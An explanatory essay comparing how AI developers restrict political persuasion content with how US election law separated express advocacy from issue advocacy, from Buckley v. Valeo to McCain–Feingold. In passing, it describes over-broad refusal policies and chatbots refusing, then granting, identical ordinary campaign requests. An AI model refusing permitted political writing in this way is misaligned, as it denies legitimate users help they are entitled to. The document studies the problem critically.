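# Drawing lines for AI models asked to write political persuasion

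## What developers are asked to write, and two kinds of rule

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can easily write political persuasion. The companies that build them have to decide which political writing the models will produce, and for whom. American judges and lawmakers have worked on a similar problem since 1976, when the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* that the government could regulate spending on explicit appeals to vote for or against a candidate but could not regulate debate about public issues. Most political talk mixes the two, and much of the later law deals with that overlap.

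People ask AI models for political writing of many kinds and on very different scales. A candidate for city council wants a speech, and a retired teacher wants a letter to the editor supporting that candidate. A consultant wants a thirty-second attack ad on the candidate's opponent. A student wants an essay in favour of a carbon tax. A campaign manager wants ten thousand text messages, each adapted to the recipient's age, street and voting record.

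Few people would object to the essay and many would hesitate over the texts, but it is hard to say where between them a developer should start refusing. Refusing anything that favours a named candidate would rule out the letter to the editor, an ordinary part of democratic politics, and would allow the essay even if the opponent's rivals printed it on a leaflet. Refusing attacks would block an ad that accurately recites a voting record but allow a speech full of exaggerations. A limit on volume would miss a single letter written to exploit one person's fears. A developer also can't decide much from the wording alone, because a campaign could cut the speech into paragraphs and send those out as the ten thousand messages.

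Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Washington Post that it made no sense for OpenAI to let a campaign use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) reproduces much of the Post's report. Public opinion doesn't provide an obvious place to draw the line. In August 2025, OpenAI compared how members of the public ranked model answers with how a model applying the company's specification ranked them. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered.

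### Three places where a line takes effect

A developer can act on a request through its contract with the customer, through the training of the model, or through monitoring of accounts.

A usage policy is the set of contract terms that tell customers what they may not do with a model. It binds customers even when the model would produce what they ask for. In 2023 OpenAI told FiscalNote, a company that supplies data to lobbyists, that it could not advertise the use of ChatGPT for politics, although no model had refused a request. FiscalNote then removed the offending lines from a press release, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. OpenAI's present policy restricts "scaled campaign messaging", which is material generated or distributed in volume for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*,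 a help page that interprets the policy, a campaign may get help with a speech or talking points that a person will deliver. It may not produce campaign emails or texts, or messages tailored to individuals or segments of voters, even if a human checks each one before it goes out.

Training works on the model itself, which answers or declines each request as it arrives. OpenAI describes the behaviour it is aiming for in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to write a persuasive speech for "Candidate X" when the audience is general, but to decline a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or a set of posts meant to stir up anti-government feeling among young British adults. The distinction depends on whether the message is aimed at a particular person or group, and has little to do with how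 many copies are made or whether they are sent by email.

Monitoring covers many conversations, often after the model has answered. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers, which are programs that flag likely violations, and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. OpenAI has similar teams. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, it also started an effort to stop its models from acting on their own or serving uses that break its terms, according to Parks's *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (2026). The usual penalty for a violation is a restricted or closed account.

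These layers can disagree about the same request because they use different information and sometimes different criteria. The Model Spec lets the model write a campaign email addressed to every voter in a state, because the email singles out nobody, but the usage policy forbids it. The Model Spec has the model refuse to write a letter designed to win 32-year-old Black men over to abortion bans, which is one of OpenAI's own examples. The usage policy's ban on campaign messaging would not cover that letter, because the ban applies only to candidates, parties and ballot measures, not to abortion policy in general. Reading only one of the two documents would therefore give a wrong idea of what OpenAI permits.

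OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec describes the model rather than the whole product, which has usage policies, monitoring and enforcement as further layers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells customers that running into a real-time block "does not by itself indicate a violation". There is a decent argument for such overlap, since one layer may catch what another misses. But the overlap is hard on honest users, who cannot tell from a refusal whether their request broke a rule, or from an answer whether it was allowed.

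Models also depart from the documents their developers write. In the summer of 2026, the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. ChatGPT wrote several, but declined the same prompt some weeks later. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate and refused an identical request later that day.

A more systematic study, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It took three developers' published specifications, generated twenty test prompts for each statement, and had language models grade the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's specification 79% of the time on average, and less often on the statement about avoiding political manipulation. The exact number deserves little weight, because newer models have replaced the ones in the study and the graders could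 be very literal. They marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, for example, because the specification called for generic advice in emergencies. But OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully follow the Spec. Training lags behind revisions of the text, and no training run covers every situation users will create. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own compliance tests, which the company began publishing in March 2026.

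Monitoring sometimes catches misuse that isn't apparent from the request itself. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI banned China-linked accounts whose operators had used ChatGPT to write posts and comments about US tariffs and data centres. Investigators worked out what the material was for after ChatGPT had produced it. Thousands of Americans could have asked in good faith for a comment complaining that data centres raise electricity bills.

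### Advocacy, bright lines and weighing

Election lawyers distinguish *express advocacy* from *issue advocacy*. Express advocacy explicitly urges people to elect or defeat an identified candidate, as in "Vote for Garcia on Tuesday." Issue advocacy argues about a policy or public question without explicitly urging a vote, as in "These bus cuts will strand night-shift workers, so call City Hall."

The law can separate them by a *bright-line rule*, which an official applies by checking a few stated facts with little judgement. An example is a cap of 500 campaign messages per account per day. The law can also use a *multi-factor test*, under which someone weighs several circumstances, none of them decisive. For example, a reviewer might consider a message's timing, audience, tone and sponsor together before calling it campaigning.

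Either kind can go wrong in two ways. *Over-inclusion* means catching what a rule was not meant to catch. If a legislature tried to stop disguised campaigning by banning ads that name a candidate in the month before an election, it would also block a charity's ad asking a senator running for re-election to support a hospital bill. *Under-inclusion* means missing what a rule was meant to catch. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Express Advocacy*, many courts after *Buckley* applied a "magic words" test, which looked for phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", and groups responded with ads that pictured the candidates they opposed but left those phrases out. Under the definition in Ballotpedia's *Issue advocacy*, an ad about broad issues that doesn't expressly state support or opposition counts as issue advocacy, whatever its makers intended.

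AI developers have made the mistakes of banning too much and letting too much through. Anthropic prohibited all types of lobbying and campaign content for years before revisiting the ban in August 2025. Read literally, the ban covered a residents' group asking for help with a letter to the council about a pedestrian crossing. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reported that ChatGPT was still writing messages aimed at suburban women in 2023, despite a policy against demographic targeting. The policy's wording was broad enough to cover those messages, but OpenAI failed to enforce it.

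The usual account of how much work each kind of rule takes comes from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge decides the content afterwards. A bright-line rule is a rule in this sense, and a multi-factor test is close to a standard. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to investigate in advance which speeds are safe. Standards take more work to apply, because every driver has to guess what a court would think reasonable and every court has to work it out again.

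So the choice depends heavily on how often people will apply the rule. Suppose a precise rule costs $200,000 more to draft than a vague standard and saves ten cents each time someone applies it. The rule recovers its extra cost after two million decisions. A court that hears a few advocacy cases a year would never make that many, but a popular chatbot might. On this reasoning, developers should lean towards rules.

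Two complications weaken that conclusion. First, a language model can weigh context in seconds, which makes a standard much easier for the developer to apply. Users still have to guess how it will be applied, however, and a model that weighs circumstances afresh may give different answers to the same prompt. OpenAI defends specific guidance partly because it reduces variation between similar requests. Second, Kaplow himself separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content, a distinction he restates in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). Rules and standards can each be crude or detailed. Over-inclusion often comes from drawing too few distinctions, and a developer can add more without giving up on rules, provided it is willing to do the drafting and users are willing to read the result.

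### How far election law is a guide

The comparison with election law holds best for the drafting problem. Legislators and developers both have to use some observable feature of a message, such as its wording, audience, timing or volume, as a proxy for the harm they care about, and people who want to evade the rule will change that feature and keep the rest. OpenAI anticipates this in a Model Spec example where a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to argue him out of supporting Candidate X. The model should give general arguments for the other side without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

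The comparison is much weaker on who may draw the line. The First Amendment restrains governments, so Congress cannot simply ban attack ads. It does not stop a private company from declining to write them, or from declining to write about politics at all.

The Supreme Court has gone further and suggested that some private line-drawing is protected speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting the power of large social media platforms to remove, demote or label users' posts; the Texas law barred them from doing so on the basis of viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), compared a platform's main feed to a newspaper or a parade, whose editors or organisers decide what to include. On this view, a platform that selects and ranks other people's posts under its own guidelines is engaged in expression, and a state may not override its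 choices in order to correct the balance of opinion.

It is unclear how much this protects AI developers. The Court vacated both appeals court judgments because neither court had examined everything the laws covered, and it sent the cases back without striking down either law. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* therefore treats the principles about curation as dicta, remarks that were not necessary to the decision and do not strictly bind later courts. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the protection as covering mainly a platform's enforcement of its own content guidelines. A developer's refusal under a published policy looks somewhat similar. But the case concerned posts that users had already written, while a chatbot composes new text on instruction, so a court could find the parallel with a newspaper editor either stronger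 or weaker. For now, a state that wanted to force a developer to treat both parties' requests alike would have to address *Moody*, though the developer could choose to treat them alike voluntarily.

Refusal also does less to a speaker than a legal penalty. A campaign that ChatGPT refuses to help can write the text itself or try another model, while a group that breaks campaign finance law may owe a fine wherever it bought its ads. In January 2024 OpenAI cut off Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate independently. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model (The Verge, *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*). A developer's overly broad rule therefore usually harms free expression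 less than an overly broad statute, but a developer's strict rule also stops less of what it targets. Both differences shrink if the leading developers all refuse the same things and the alternatives are noticeably worse. A user who is refused also lacks protections that a court would provide, such as a hearing and written reasons.

Finally, developers and courts have different evidence. A court normally has to infer an ad's purpose from its words and pictures, while a developer has the instructions that produced the text. A judge may see nothing wrong in a friendly letter about the mayor's record, even though the prompt asked for something to prey on a particular man's money worries. A developer can also track how much text is requested. In 2023 OpenAI was already building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that looked like campaign or lobbying material. But the model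 answering a request has only the current interaction, and OpenAI acknowledges that this rarely shows the user's full situation or what will happen to the text. Election regulators can find out when and where an ad aired, and often who paid for it. A developer may know that one account asked for four hundred versions of a message about property taxes but never learn whether anybody sent them.

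## Buckley v. Valeo: regulating only explicit calls to vote

In 1974 Congress made it a crime for an individual or group to spend more than $1,000 a year "relative to a clearly identified candidate" for federal office. The limit was aimed at people acting independently of any campaign. Candidates and established parties had their own, higher limits, and most of the press was exempt. Violators risked a fine of up to $25,000 or a year in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *Buckley v. Valeo* that a single quarter-page advertisement in a big-city newspaper would have exceeded the limit. The plaintiffs included the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Mississippi Republican Party.

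### From "relative to" to express words

Congress had defined "expenditure", "candidate" and "clearly identified", but not "relative to". That phrase could cover a pamphlet about a senator's farm bill as well as a poster asking people to vote the senator out. The justices read it more narrowly, as "advocating the election or defeat of such candidate", because the same sentence of the law used those words when adding up a person's spending. The appeals court had thought this reading cured the vagueness. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people can also argue about what counts as advocating someone's defeat.

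Issues and candidates are hard to separate. Officeholders sponsor bills and make government decisions, so criticism of a bill reflects on its sponsor. Candidates run on their positions, and campaigns create public issues of their own. The Court wrote that the distinction between discussing candidates and advocating their election "may often dissolve in practical application". If a group campaigns against a dam project in the October before an election, and the local congresswoman is the project's main backer, the group may want to stop the dam, to unseat her, or both.

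The justices thought speakers would be left guessing if a court decided the matter by asking what the group intended or how its readers took the message. They relied on *Thomas v. Collins*, a 1945 case about a registration requirement for labour organisers, in which the Court had considered the line between praising unions and inviting people to join one. No speaker could be sure that listeners would not hear praise as an invitation, and the Court wrote that such a test "compels the speaker to hedge and trim". Cautious people would stay well short of the legal limit because they could not tell where it was, and the threat of prison would make them more cautious still.

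Some of the parties suggested that the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency Congress had just created to enforce the law, could issue advisory opinions on doubtful cases. The Court answered in a footnote that only candidates, federal officeholders and political committees had a right to request one, which excluded most of the people the government could prosecute.

To keep the limit from being too vague, the Court based it on wording, applying it only to messages that call "in express terms" on voters to elect or reject a clearly identified candidate. Congress had already taken a similar approach to identifying the candidate, requiring a name, a picture or some other unambiguous reference, such as "the Governor of Iowa".

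Footnote 52 of the opinion gives examples of express words of support ("vote for", "elect", "support", "cast your ballot for", "Smith for Congress") and opposition ("vote against", "defeat", "reject"). The magic words test is based on these phrases. But the Court introduced them with "such as", and lawyers spent the next two decades arguing about what else belonged on the list.

### The limit falls, the definition survives

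The Court then struck down the narrowed spending limit, partly because the narrowing had made it easy to evade. The government had defended the limit as a way to stop wealthy people from getting around the separate limits on contributions by buying advertisements for a candidate instead of giving the candidate money. Under the narrowed limit, a donor could spend a million dollars on advertisements praising a senator's record, leave out the request for votes, and expect much the same gratitude as for a contribution. The Court wrote that it would "naively underestimate the ingenuity and resourcefulness" of people who wanted to buy influence to believe they would find this difficult.

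The Court would probably have struck down the limit even if nobody could evade it. It considered independent spending less corrupting than a contribution to a candidate. The law already treated spending arranged with a campaign as a contribution, and an advertisement bought without consulting the candidate might do the campaign little good or even harm it. The Court also rejected the argument that the limit would give people a more equal voice, holding that restricting some speakers to make others relatively louder was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

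The Court upheld a separate disclosure provision under the same narrow reading. It required individuals and groups to report spending of more than $100 a year "for the purpose of … influencing" a federal election. The Court found that phrase vague for similar reasons and confined it to express advocacy. Evasion matters less for a reporting rule than for a spending limit. A limit does little to prevent corruption if most donors can get round it, but voters can still learn from the reports who paid for openly electoral advertisements.

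The Court assumed that spending by candidates, by groups they controlled, and by groups whose major purpose was to nominate or elect someone was campaign-related by definition. For other speakers, a reporting duty depended on the wording of the message. A developer that knows an account belongs to a campaign could likewise treat its messages as campaign-related without analyzing each one.

### Three disputes about what counts as express

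Congress wrote the express advocacy standard into the statute in 1976. Two years later an anti-abortion group, Massachusetts Citizens for Life, published a "Special Edition" before the state's primary elections. It printed over 100,000 copies, though its ordinary newsletter had never gone to more than 6,000 people. On the front page, the group promised readers everything they needed to know "to vote pro-life". Inside, it listed about 400 candidates and marked each with a "y" or an "n" on three issues. It printed photographs of only thirteen, all of whom agreed with it on all three, and included a coupon readers could use to take the names of "pro-life" candidates to the polls. It also printed a disclaimer beside the final "VOTE PRO-LIFE" that the edition did not endorse any particular candidate.

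The group was a corporation, and federal law barred corporations from spending their general funds in connection with federal elections. Justice Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court in 1986, held that this ban also covered only express advocacy, but that the Special Edition was express advocacy. In it, the group told readers to vote for "pro-life" candidates and identified those candidates. Brennan wrote that this was "in effect" an explicit directive to vote for named people, only "marginally less direct than 'Vote for Smith'", and that the disclaimer did not change that. The group still won, because a majority held that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to an organisation formed to promote political ideas, with no shareholders and no money from businesses or unions.

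Both sides of the later argument could cite this decision. Supporters of a strict test could point out that the newsletter contained the word "vote" and that Brennan treated language like that in footnote 52 as necessary. Supporters of a looser test could quote "in effect", since readers had to combine an instruction on one page with photographs on another.

The second dispute concerned an advertisement that used none of the listed phrases. On 28 October 1980, a week before the presidential election, Harvey Furgatch bought a full page in the New York Times under the heading "Don't let him do it". The text accused President Jimmy Carter of degrading the electoral process, trying to buy cities and industries with public funds, and setting groups of voters against each other. After one of the charges, it added, "And we let him." It said that if Carter succeeded in hiding his record, the country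 would face four more years of "incoherencies, ineptness and illusion", and then repeated the heading. Furgatch also ran the page in the Boston Globe. He spent about $25,000 on the two and reported none of it to the FEC.

The trial judge dismissed the FEC's case. According to the FEC's summary, the judge found that the advertisement did not expressly recommend voting Carter out. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision in January 1987. Judge Farris (1987), in *Federal Election Commission, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Harvey Furgatch, Defendant-appellee*, wrote that people can urge a vote in English without using any of the eight phrases, and that a test requiring them would make the statute largely ineffective. Under the ruling, courts should read a message as a whole. They could use context to clarify its words, but not to add a meaning the words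 did not have, and the speaker's private intention alone could not decide the matter.

Farris divided the test into three parts:

- The message must be unmistakable, with only one plausible meaning.
- It must make a clear plea for action, so merely giving information is not enough.
- The action must clearly be a vote for or against a particular candidate. If reasonable people could think the speaker wanted something else, the message is not express advocacy.

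The trial judge had focused on what "it" meant in "Don't let him do it". Farris thought "don't let him" mattered more, because it was a command. The advertisement did not say how to obey, but he reasoned that newspaper readers could not sue Carter for his remarks or arrest him, and that someone seeking impeachment would have addressed a different audience. Readers could only vote for someone else, and the advertisement's date made that clearer. Farris also noted that Furgatch attacked Carter's character and campaign conduct, not a position on an issue. In 1980 another appeals court had cleared a tax group's leaflet that criticised a congressman's voting record but never mentioned an election, his party or his candidacy.

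Furgatch's best argument was that if the message were express, nobody would be debating its meaning. The court had no good reply. Farris agreed with the trial judge that the case was "a very close call", then concluded that reasonable minds could not dispute what the advertisement urged, even though the trial judge had disputed it. The court seems to have read the advertisement correctly, but a test that requires all reasonable readers to agree is awkward to apply when the judges themselves disagree.

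Most other courts preferred a stricter test. When the FEC pursued the Christian Action Network over a commercial about Bill Clinton's supposed plans for gay rights, the Fourth Circuit took the Supreme Court's cases to require "explicit words" of electoral advocacy.

The third dispute involved the Christian Coalition, a conservative religious group. According to the Federalist Society's *Free Speech and the Christian Coalition Case*, the FEC wanted the court to consider the speaker's intent, the audience's understanding and the outside context, while the Coalition wanted a bright-line rule based on explicit words. In *Federal Election Com'n v. Christian Coalition*, Judge Green (1999) adopted a test closer to the Coalition's position. A message had to contain an explicit directive, at least in effect, and courts should look for it first in the verbs. An active verb, or an equivalent such as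 "Smith for Congress", had to urge electoral action unmistakably when read alongside the rest of the message and its timing. Electoral action included campaigning and donating as well as voting.

Green applied this to three texts. The first was a speech that the Coalition's director, Ralph Reed, gave in Montana in January 1992. After describing politics as a war fought with ballots, Reed said, "We're going to see Pat Williams sent bags packing back to Montana". Williams was the local Democratic congressman, and Reed promised to come back and help. Green accepted that the message was unmistakable but called it "prophecy rather than advocacy", since Reed predicted a defeat without telling the audience to bring it about.

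The second was a 1994 national mailing that cost the Coalition about $930,000. It urged Christians to "get organized" before the elections and enclosed a scorecard of congressional votes. The mailing contained directives, but a reasonable reader could take them as a call to lobby all the candidates. The scorecard didn't show who was running or what score earned the Coalition's support. Without knowing how the opponent rated, a reader could not tell whether a member who had agreed with the Coalition 59% of the time deserved a vote.

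Only the third text, a letter from the Coalition's Georgia affiliate, counted as an explicit call to vote. It opened by announcing the primary elections and offered material to help readers prepare for their "trip to the voting booth". It said Newt Gingrich was the only sitting congressman with a primary contest and called him "a Christian Coalition 100 percenter". It told readers to save the scorecard for November, when the others would face opponents. Green inferred that readers would not need the scorecard in the primary because the letter had already told them whom to choose. Using a noun in place of the verb "vote" did not exempt the letter. According to the FEC, the Coalition paid $45,000 in 2000 to settle this and the remaining issues in the case, including its gift of a mailing list to a Senate campaign.

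These results are hard to explain by the verbs alone. The Georgia letter had no verb telling anyone to vote for Gingrich, and Green reached that meaning through a chain of inferences. Reed's listeners needed fewer inferences to see what he wanted. Timing and audience probably explain the different results, since the letter went to voters just before a primary and Reed spoke ten months before the general election. So even a judge who favoured a narrow test relied on context to apply it.

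### The FEC's two-part definition

In 1995 the FEC put both approaches into one regulation, 11 CFR 100.22. The current text in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still has two parts, and a message that meets either one counts as "expressly advocating".

Part (a) starts from footnote 52. It covers phrases such as "re-elect your Congressman" and "reject the incumbent", as well as "vote Pro-Life" with a list of candidates described as Pro-Life, the situation in *Massachusetts Citizens for Life*. It also covers slogans and single words that in context can only be urging a candidate's election or defeat, such as "Nixon's the One" and "Mondale!". Even this part requires some interpretation, because "Mondale!" is an appeal for votes on a bumper sticker but could also be the headline of a magazine profile.

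Part (b) largely follows *Furgatch*. It covers a message if a reasonable person, considering it as a whole and with limited reference to outside events such as an approaching election, could see it only as advocating a candidate's election or defeat. The electoral portion must have only one meaning, and reasonable people could not disagree about whether it encourages electing or defeating someone or some other action. The FEC left out Farris's separate requirement of a clear plea for action. By the time Green wrote, two appeals courts and a district court had held the regulation invalid because it exceeded the FEC's authority, and challenges to part (b) continued for years.

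### What a word list gains and loses

The main argument for a word list is that it gives speakers notice of what is regulated. A volunteer can check a leaflet against the list before printing it, without hiring a lawyer or predicting how strangers will react. This mattered a great deal in *Buckley* because the penalty was criminal. A chatbot's refusal harms a speaker much less, so a developer can accept more vagueness than Congress could, although a misjudgement could do more harm to a customer whose business depends on its account.

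A list should also make decisions quicker. Green treated express advocacy as a pure question of law, so a judge could rule without a trial once the parties agreed on who had spoken and what they had said. The Ninth Circuit ruled on Furgatch's ad more than six years after the election. The Christian Coalition case took seven years from the first complaint, but much of that dispute concerned the group's dealings with campaigns, which no list of words could have resolved.

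Officials applying a list also don't need to investigate motives. That protects speakers from an intrusive inquiry and gives officials less opportunity to find bad intentions mainly among their opponents. *Furgatch* offers some of the same protection because it also gives little weight to private intent, but it gives judges more discretion to decide what a reasonable reader would think.

Regulating only explicit calls to vote allows the evasion that the Court predicted in 1976. Green conceded that clearing Reed's speech looked formalistic, and blamed the Supreme Court for requiring a choice between "a toothless provision and one with an overbite". By the 1990s groups were running advertisements like one reproduced in *The New Campaign Finance Sourcebook*. It accused the congressional candidate Bill Yellowtail of hitting his wife, and ended by asking viewers to call and tell him to "support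 family values".

A simple keyword filter would flag that advertisement because it contains "support", one of the words in footnote 52, even though the word refers to what Yellowtail should support, not to whether anyone should support or oppose him. The same filter would block "Ask Senator Jones to vote against the dam", which is ordinary lobbying, and let Furgatch's full-page advertisement through. A language model could read well enough to avoid the first two mistakes. But it could also write appeals that avoid the listed words for anyone who asked, so a developer that refused only explicit appeals would be giving users a way around its own rule.

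## Issue ads that named candidates, and Congress's answer in 2002

A group calling itself Citizens for Reform paid for the ad against Bill Yellowtail, who was running for Congress in Montana in 1996. The Supreme Court (2003) reproduced the ad in *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* as an example of how a sponsor could campaign against a candidate without using the magic words.

The group opened its ad with the question "Who is Bill Yellowtail?", making the candidate the subject from the first line. It answered that he "preaches family values but took a swing at his wife", and gave his supposed defence, that he only slapped her and "her nose was not broken". It then said that he talked about law and order but had a felony conviction, and that he talked about protecting children but had failed to pay child support. It mentioned a public act only after this, citing his vote against child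 support enforcement without naming the bill or suggesting that another vote was coming. It ended by asking viewers to call Yellowtail and tell him to support family values.

Because the ad asked viewers to call rather than vote, it counted as issue advocacy under a strict magic words test. But the group gave callers no policy to raise, and a call could not change Yellowtail's past. The justices wrote that it "strains credulity" to treat the ad as purely a discussion of family values.

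Reformers called such messages "sham issue ads", but some were harder to classify. In *Regulating Electioneering*, Moramarco (1998) quoted an ad from the same year telling viewers that Congressman Ganske had voted 12 times out of 12 to weaken environmental protections and had taken thousands of dollars from the companies that lobbied for the bills. It ended by asking viewers to call Ganske and tell him to protect the environment. Moramarco was a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a New York institute that campaigned for tighter rules, and thought voters could not tell the ad from one by Ganske's opponent. That is probably right, but Ganske could still vote on the environment in Congress, so a call might have had some purpose.

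Other sponsors didn't ask viewers to make a phone call. In *Memorandum Opinion*, one of the trial court's opinions on the 2002 law, Judge Richard Leon quoted an ad that the Republican National Committee ran in 1996 about its presidential candidate, Bob Dole. The ad told the story of Dole's war wounds, recovery and values, and asked viewers for nothing. By contrast, Moramarco's example of plain issue advocacy is a set of ads that unions ran against the North American Free Trade Agreement in late 1993, while the Senate was considering it. Those ads named no politician, and no national election was near.

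### What sponsors gained by leaving out the words

Federal law barred corporations and unions from buying express advocacy with their general funds, and parties could buy it only with "hard money", meaning money raised within federal contribution limits. Neither restriction applied to ads without the magic words, and the sponsors of those ads could keep their identities secret. Citizens for Better Medicare, for example, was a front for an association of drug manufacturers, and Republicans for Clean Air consisted of two brothers who wanted to help a presidential candidate.

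The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center estimated that sponsors spent between $135 million and $150 million on issue ads in the 1996 elections and more than $500 million in the 2000 elections. The number of different ads rose from about 100 to more than 1,100.

Some of this money probably paid for real debate about policy. Apollonio and Carne (2005), in *Interest Group Advocacy and the Power of "Magic Words"*, cite Annenberg's finding that only 53% of issue ads in the 1998 election cycle named a candidate. But as voting approached, the share rose to 90% after 1 September, while the share that mentioned a bill or regulation fell from 81% to about 22%.

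### The *Buying Time* studies

The Brennan Center published two studies of television advertising in the 1998 and 2000 elections, both called *Buying Time*. They used recordings from 75 of the country's 210 media markets, and those 75 reached about 80% of the population.

Kenneth Goldstein, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had students read storyboards of the ads, including their text, and judge each ad's purpose. They could classify an ad as electioneering if it seemed meant to support or oppose a candidate, or as genuine issue advocacy if it seemed meant to inform people or urge action on a policy. They also answered a separate question about the ad's primary focus.

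Both sides accepted that hardly anyone used the magic words. Candidates used them in 4% of their own ads in 1998 and 5% in 2000. The political consultant Douglas Bailey testified that phrases like "vote for" were clumsy and that good advertising lets viewers reach the conclusion themselves. Kollar-Kotelly (2003), in another of the trial court's opinions in *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission*, pointed out the perverse result that corporations and unions were free to run the kind of ad that consultants recommended to candidates.

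The students' judgements about purpose were more disputed. James Gibson, a political scientist working for the law's opponents, noted that many ads the students classed as electioneering focused primarily on a policy issue. The Brennan Center asked another political scientist to respond. Lupia (2002), in *Rebuttal Report of Dr. Arthur Lupia*, replied that an ad can deal mainly with policy and still aim to win votes. The Ganske ad fits that description. Lupia also noted that Gibson's side had most of the storyboards and could have hired its own students to classify them, but never did.

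Goldstein's handling of the classifications was harder to defend. According to Roll Call's *Issue-Ad Report at Heart of Reform Debate* (2003), the Brennan Center was hurrying to finish the second study before a Senate debate in March 2001 when its staff began to doubt some of the students' answers. They phoned Goldstein at a Florida airport and read out the ads. Goldstein changed many of them from genuine to sham without seeing the storyboards. Goldstein later said the changes made little difference to the result, but they replaced the students' impressions with the judgement of someone who knew what the study was for.

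### How many genuine ads would the law catch?

Congress was considering a law on ads that named a candidate in the 60 days before a general election. The first *Buying Time* study reported that the law would have covered 7% of genuine issue ads in 1998. Gibson put the figure as high as 64%.

Lupia traced most of this gap to the choice of denominator. The Brennan Center had calculated the share of the year's genuine issue ads that the law would catch. Gibson calculated the share of ads naming a candidate in the last 60 days that were genuine. Suppose groups run 1,000 genuine issue ads in a year, and 70 of them name a candidate in the last 60 days, so the law catches 7% of genuine issue ads. If 110 ads of any kind named a candidate in that period, 64% of the ads the law catches are genuine. If 7,000 did, 1% are genuine.

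The Brennan Center's measure shows how much of the debate about issues the law would affect, while Gibson's shows what share of the ads it caught would be caught wrongly. A developer testing a rule for refusing campaign material would need to know both. Senator Olympia Snowe confused the two in the Senate in March 2002. She said the law would have caught 1% of the year's genuine issue ads that named candidates, then restated this as a claim that 99% of the ads naming candidates in the last 60 days were electioneering, which does not follow.

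The other published figures differ for several reasons:

| Share counted as genuine ads caught | Election | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1998 | The published study |
| 11.38% and 13.8% | 1998 | Separate recalculations by the study's two authors |
| 14.7% | 1998 | Two other experts on the law's side, using the second study's formula |
| 64% | 1998 | Gibson, using a different denominator and objecting to changed classifications |
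| 0.6% | 2000 | Goldstein, after changing the students' answers |
| 2.3% | 2000 | Goldstein, keeping the students' answers |
| 17% | 2000 | Judge Leon, as a share of ads in the months before the election |

The authors' recalculations are the most damaging. Their emails and memos showed that they considered the 7% figure either false or misleadingly vague, yet they and the Brennan Center decided not to correct it.

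The three trial judges disagreed about both the rule's likely error rate and how much error was acceptable. Judge Karen Henderson gave the studies no significant weight and accused the researchers of sacrificing objectivity to get a result. Kollar-Kotelly was troubled by the changed answers and gave up trying to settle the percentage, but accepted the broader finding that most of the ads were electioneering. Leon defended the studies in the most detail, then voted with Henderson to strike down the law's main definition because he thought catching 14.7% or 17% restricted too much protected speech.

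### The 2002 definition

Congress had passed the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act, often called McCain–Feingold after its Senate sponsors, in 2002. It created the category of electioneering communication, a second bright-line rule that does not depend on the words of an appeal. As the Brennan Center's *Campaign Advertising and Issue Advocacy* (2008) sets out, an ad falls into the category if it meets these conditions:

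- It runs on broadcast, cable or satellite.
- It clearly identifies a candidate for federal office.
- It runs within 60 days of a general, special or runoff election for that office, or within 30 days of a primary or a nominating convention or caucus.
- At least 50,000 people in the district or state the candidate wants to represent can receive it. This condition does not apply to ads about presidential candidates.

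Congress exempted most news stories, commentary and editorials, and certain candidate debates. Corporations and unions could no longer pay for electioneering communications from their general funds and had to use a political action committee, a separate fund that raises voluntary contributions for politics. Anyone who spent more than $10,000 on such ads in a year had to report it to the Federal Election Commission, and in many cases name donors who had given $1,000 or more.

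A sponsor can check these conditions with a calendar and a map of the station's audience. Asking viewers to call Yellowtail or avoiding the word "defeat" makes no difference. But ads that ask people to lobby a politician can meet the conditions too. In 2014 the Independence Institute wanted to run an ad urging people to ask their two senators to support a sentencing bill. One of them, Mark Udall, was seeking re-election, so the group would have had to disclose donors. The group argued in its court brief that the ad did not "electioneer" in any sense. Leon had anticipated a similar problem with bills named after their sponsors. An ad about the McCain–Feingold bill would name Senator Feingold even if its makers cared only about campaign finance.

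### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

The Supreme Court upheld the definition and the funding ban by five votes to four in December 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law*. The law's opponents argued that *Buckley* allowed Congress to regulate only express advocacy. The majority answered that the express advocacy test was only an interpretation of the vague 1974 statute, and that a statute that was neither vague nor too broad did not have to be limited to express advocacy.

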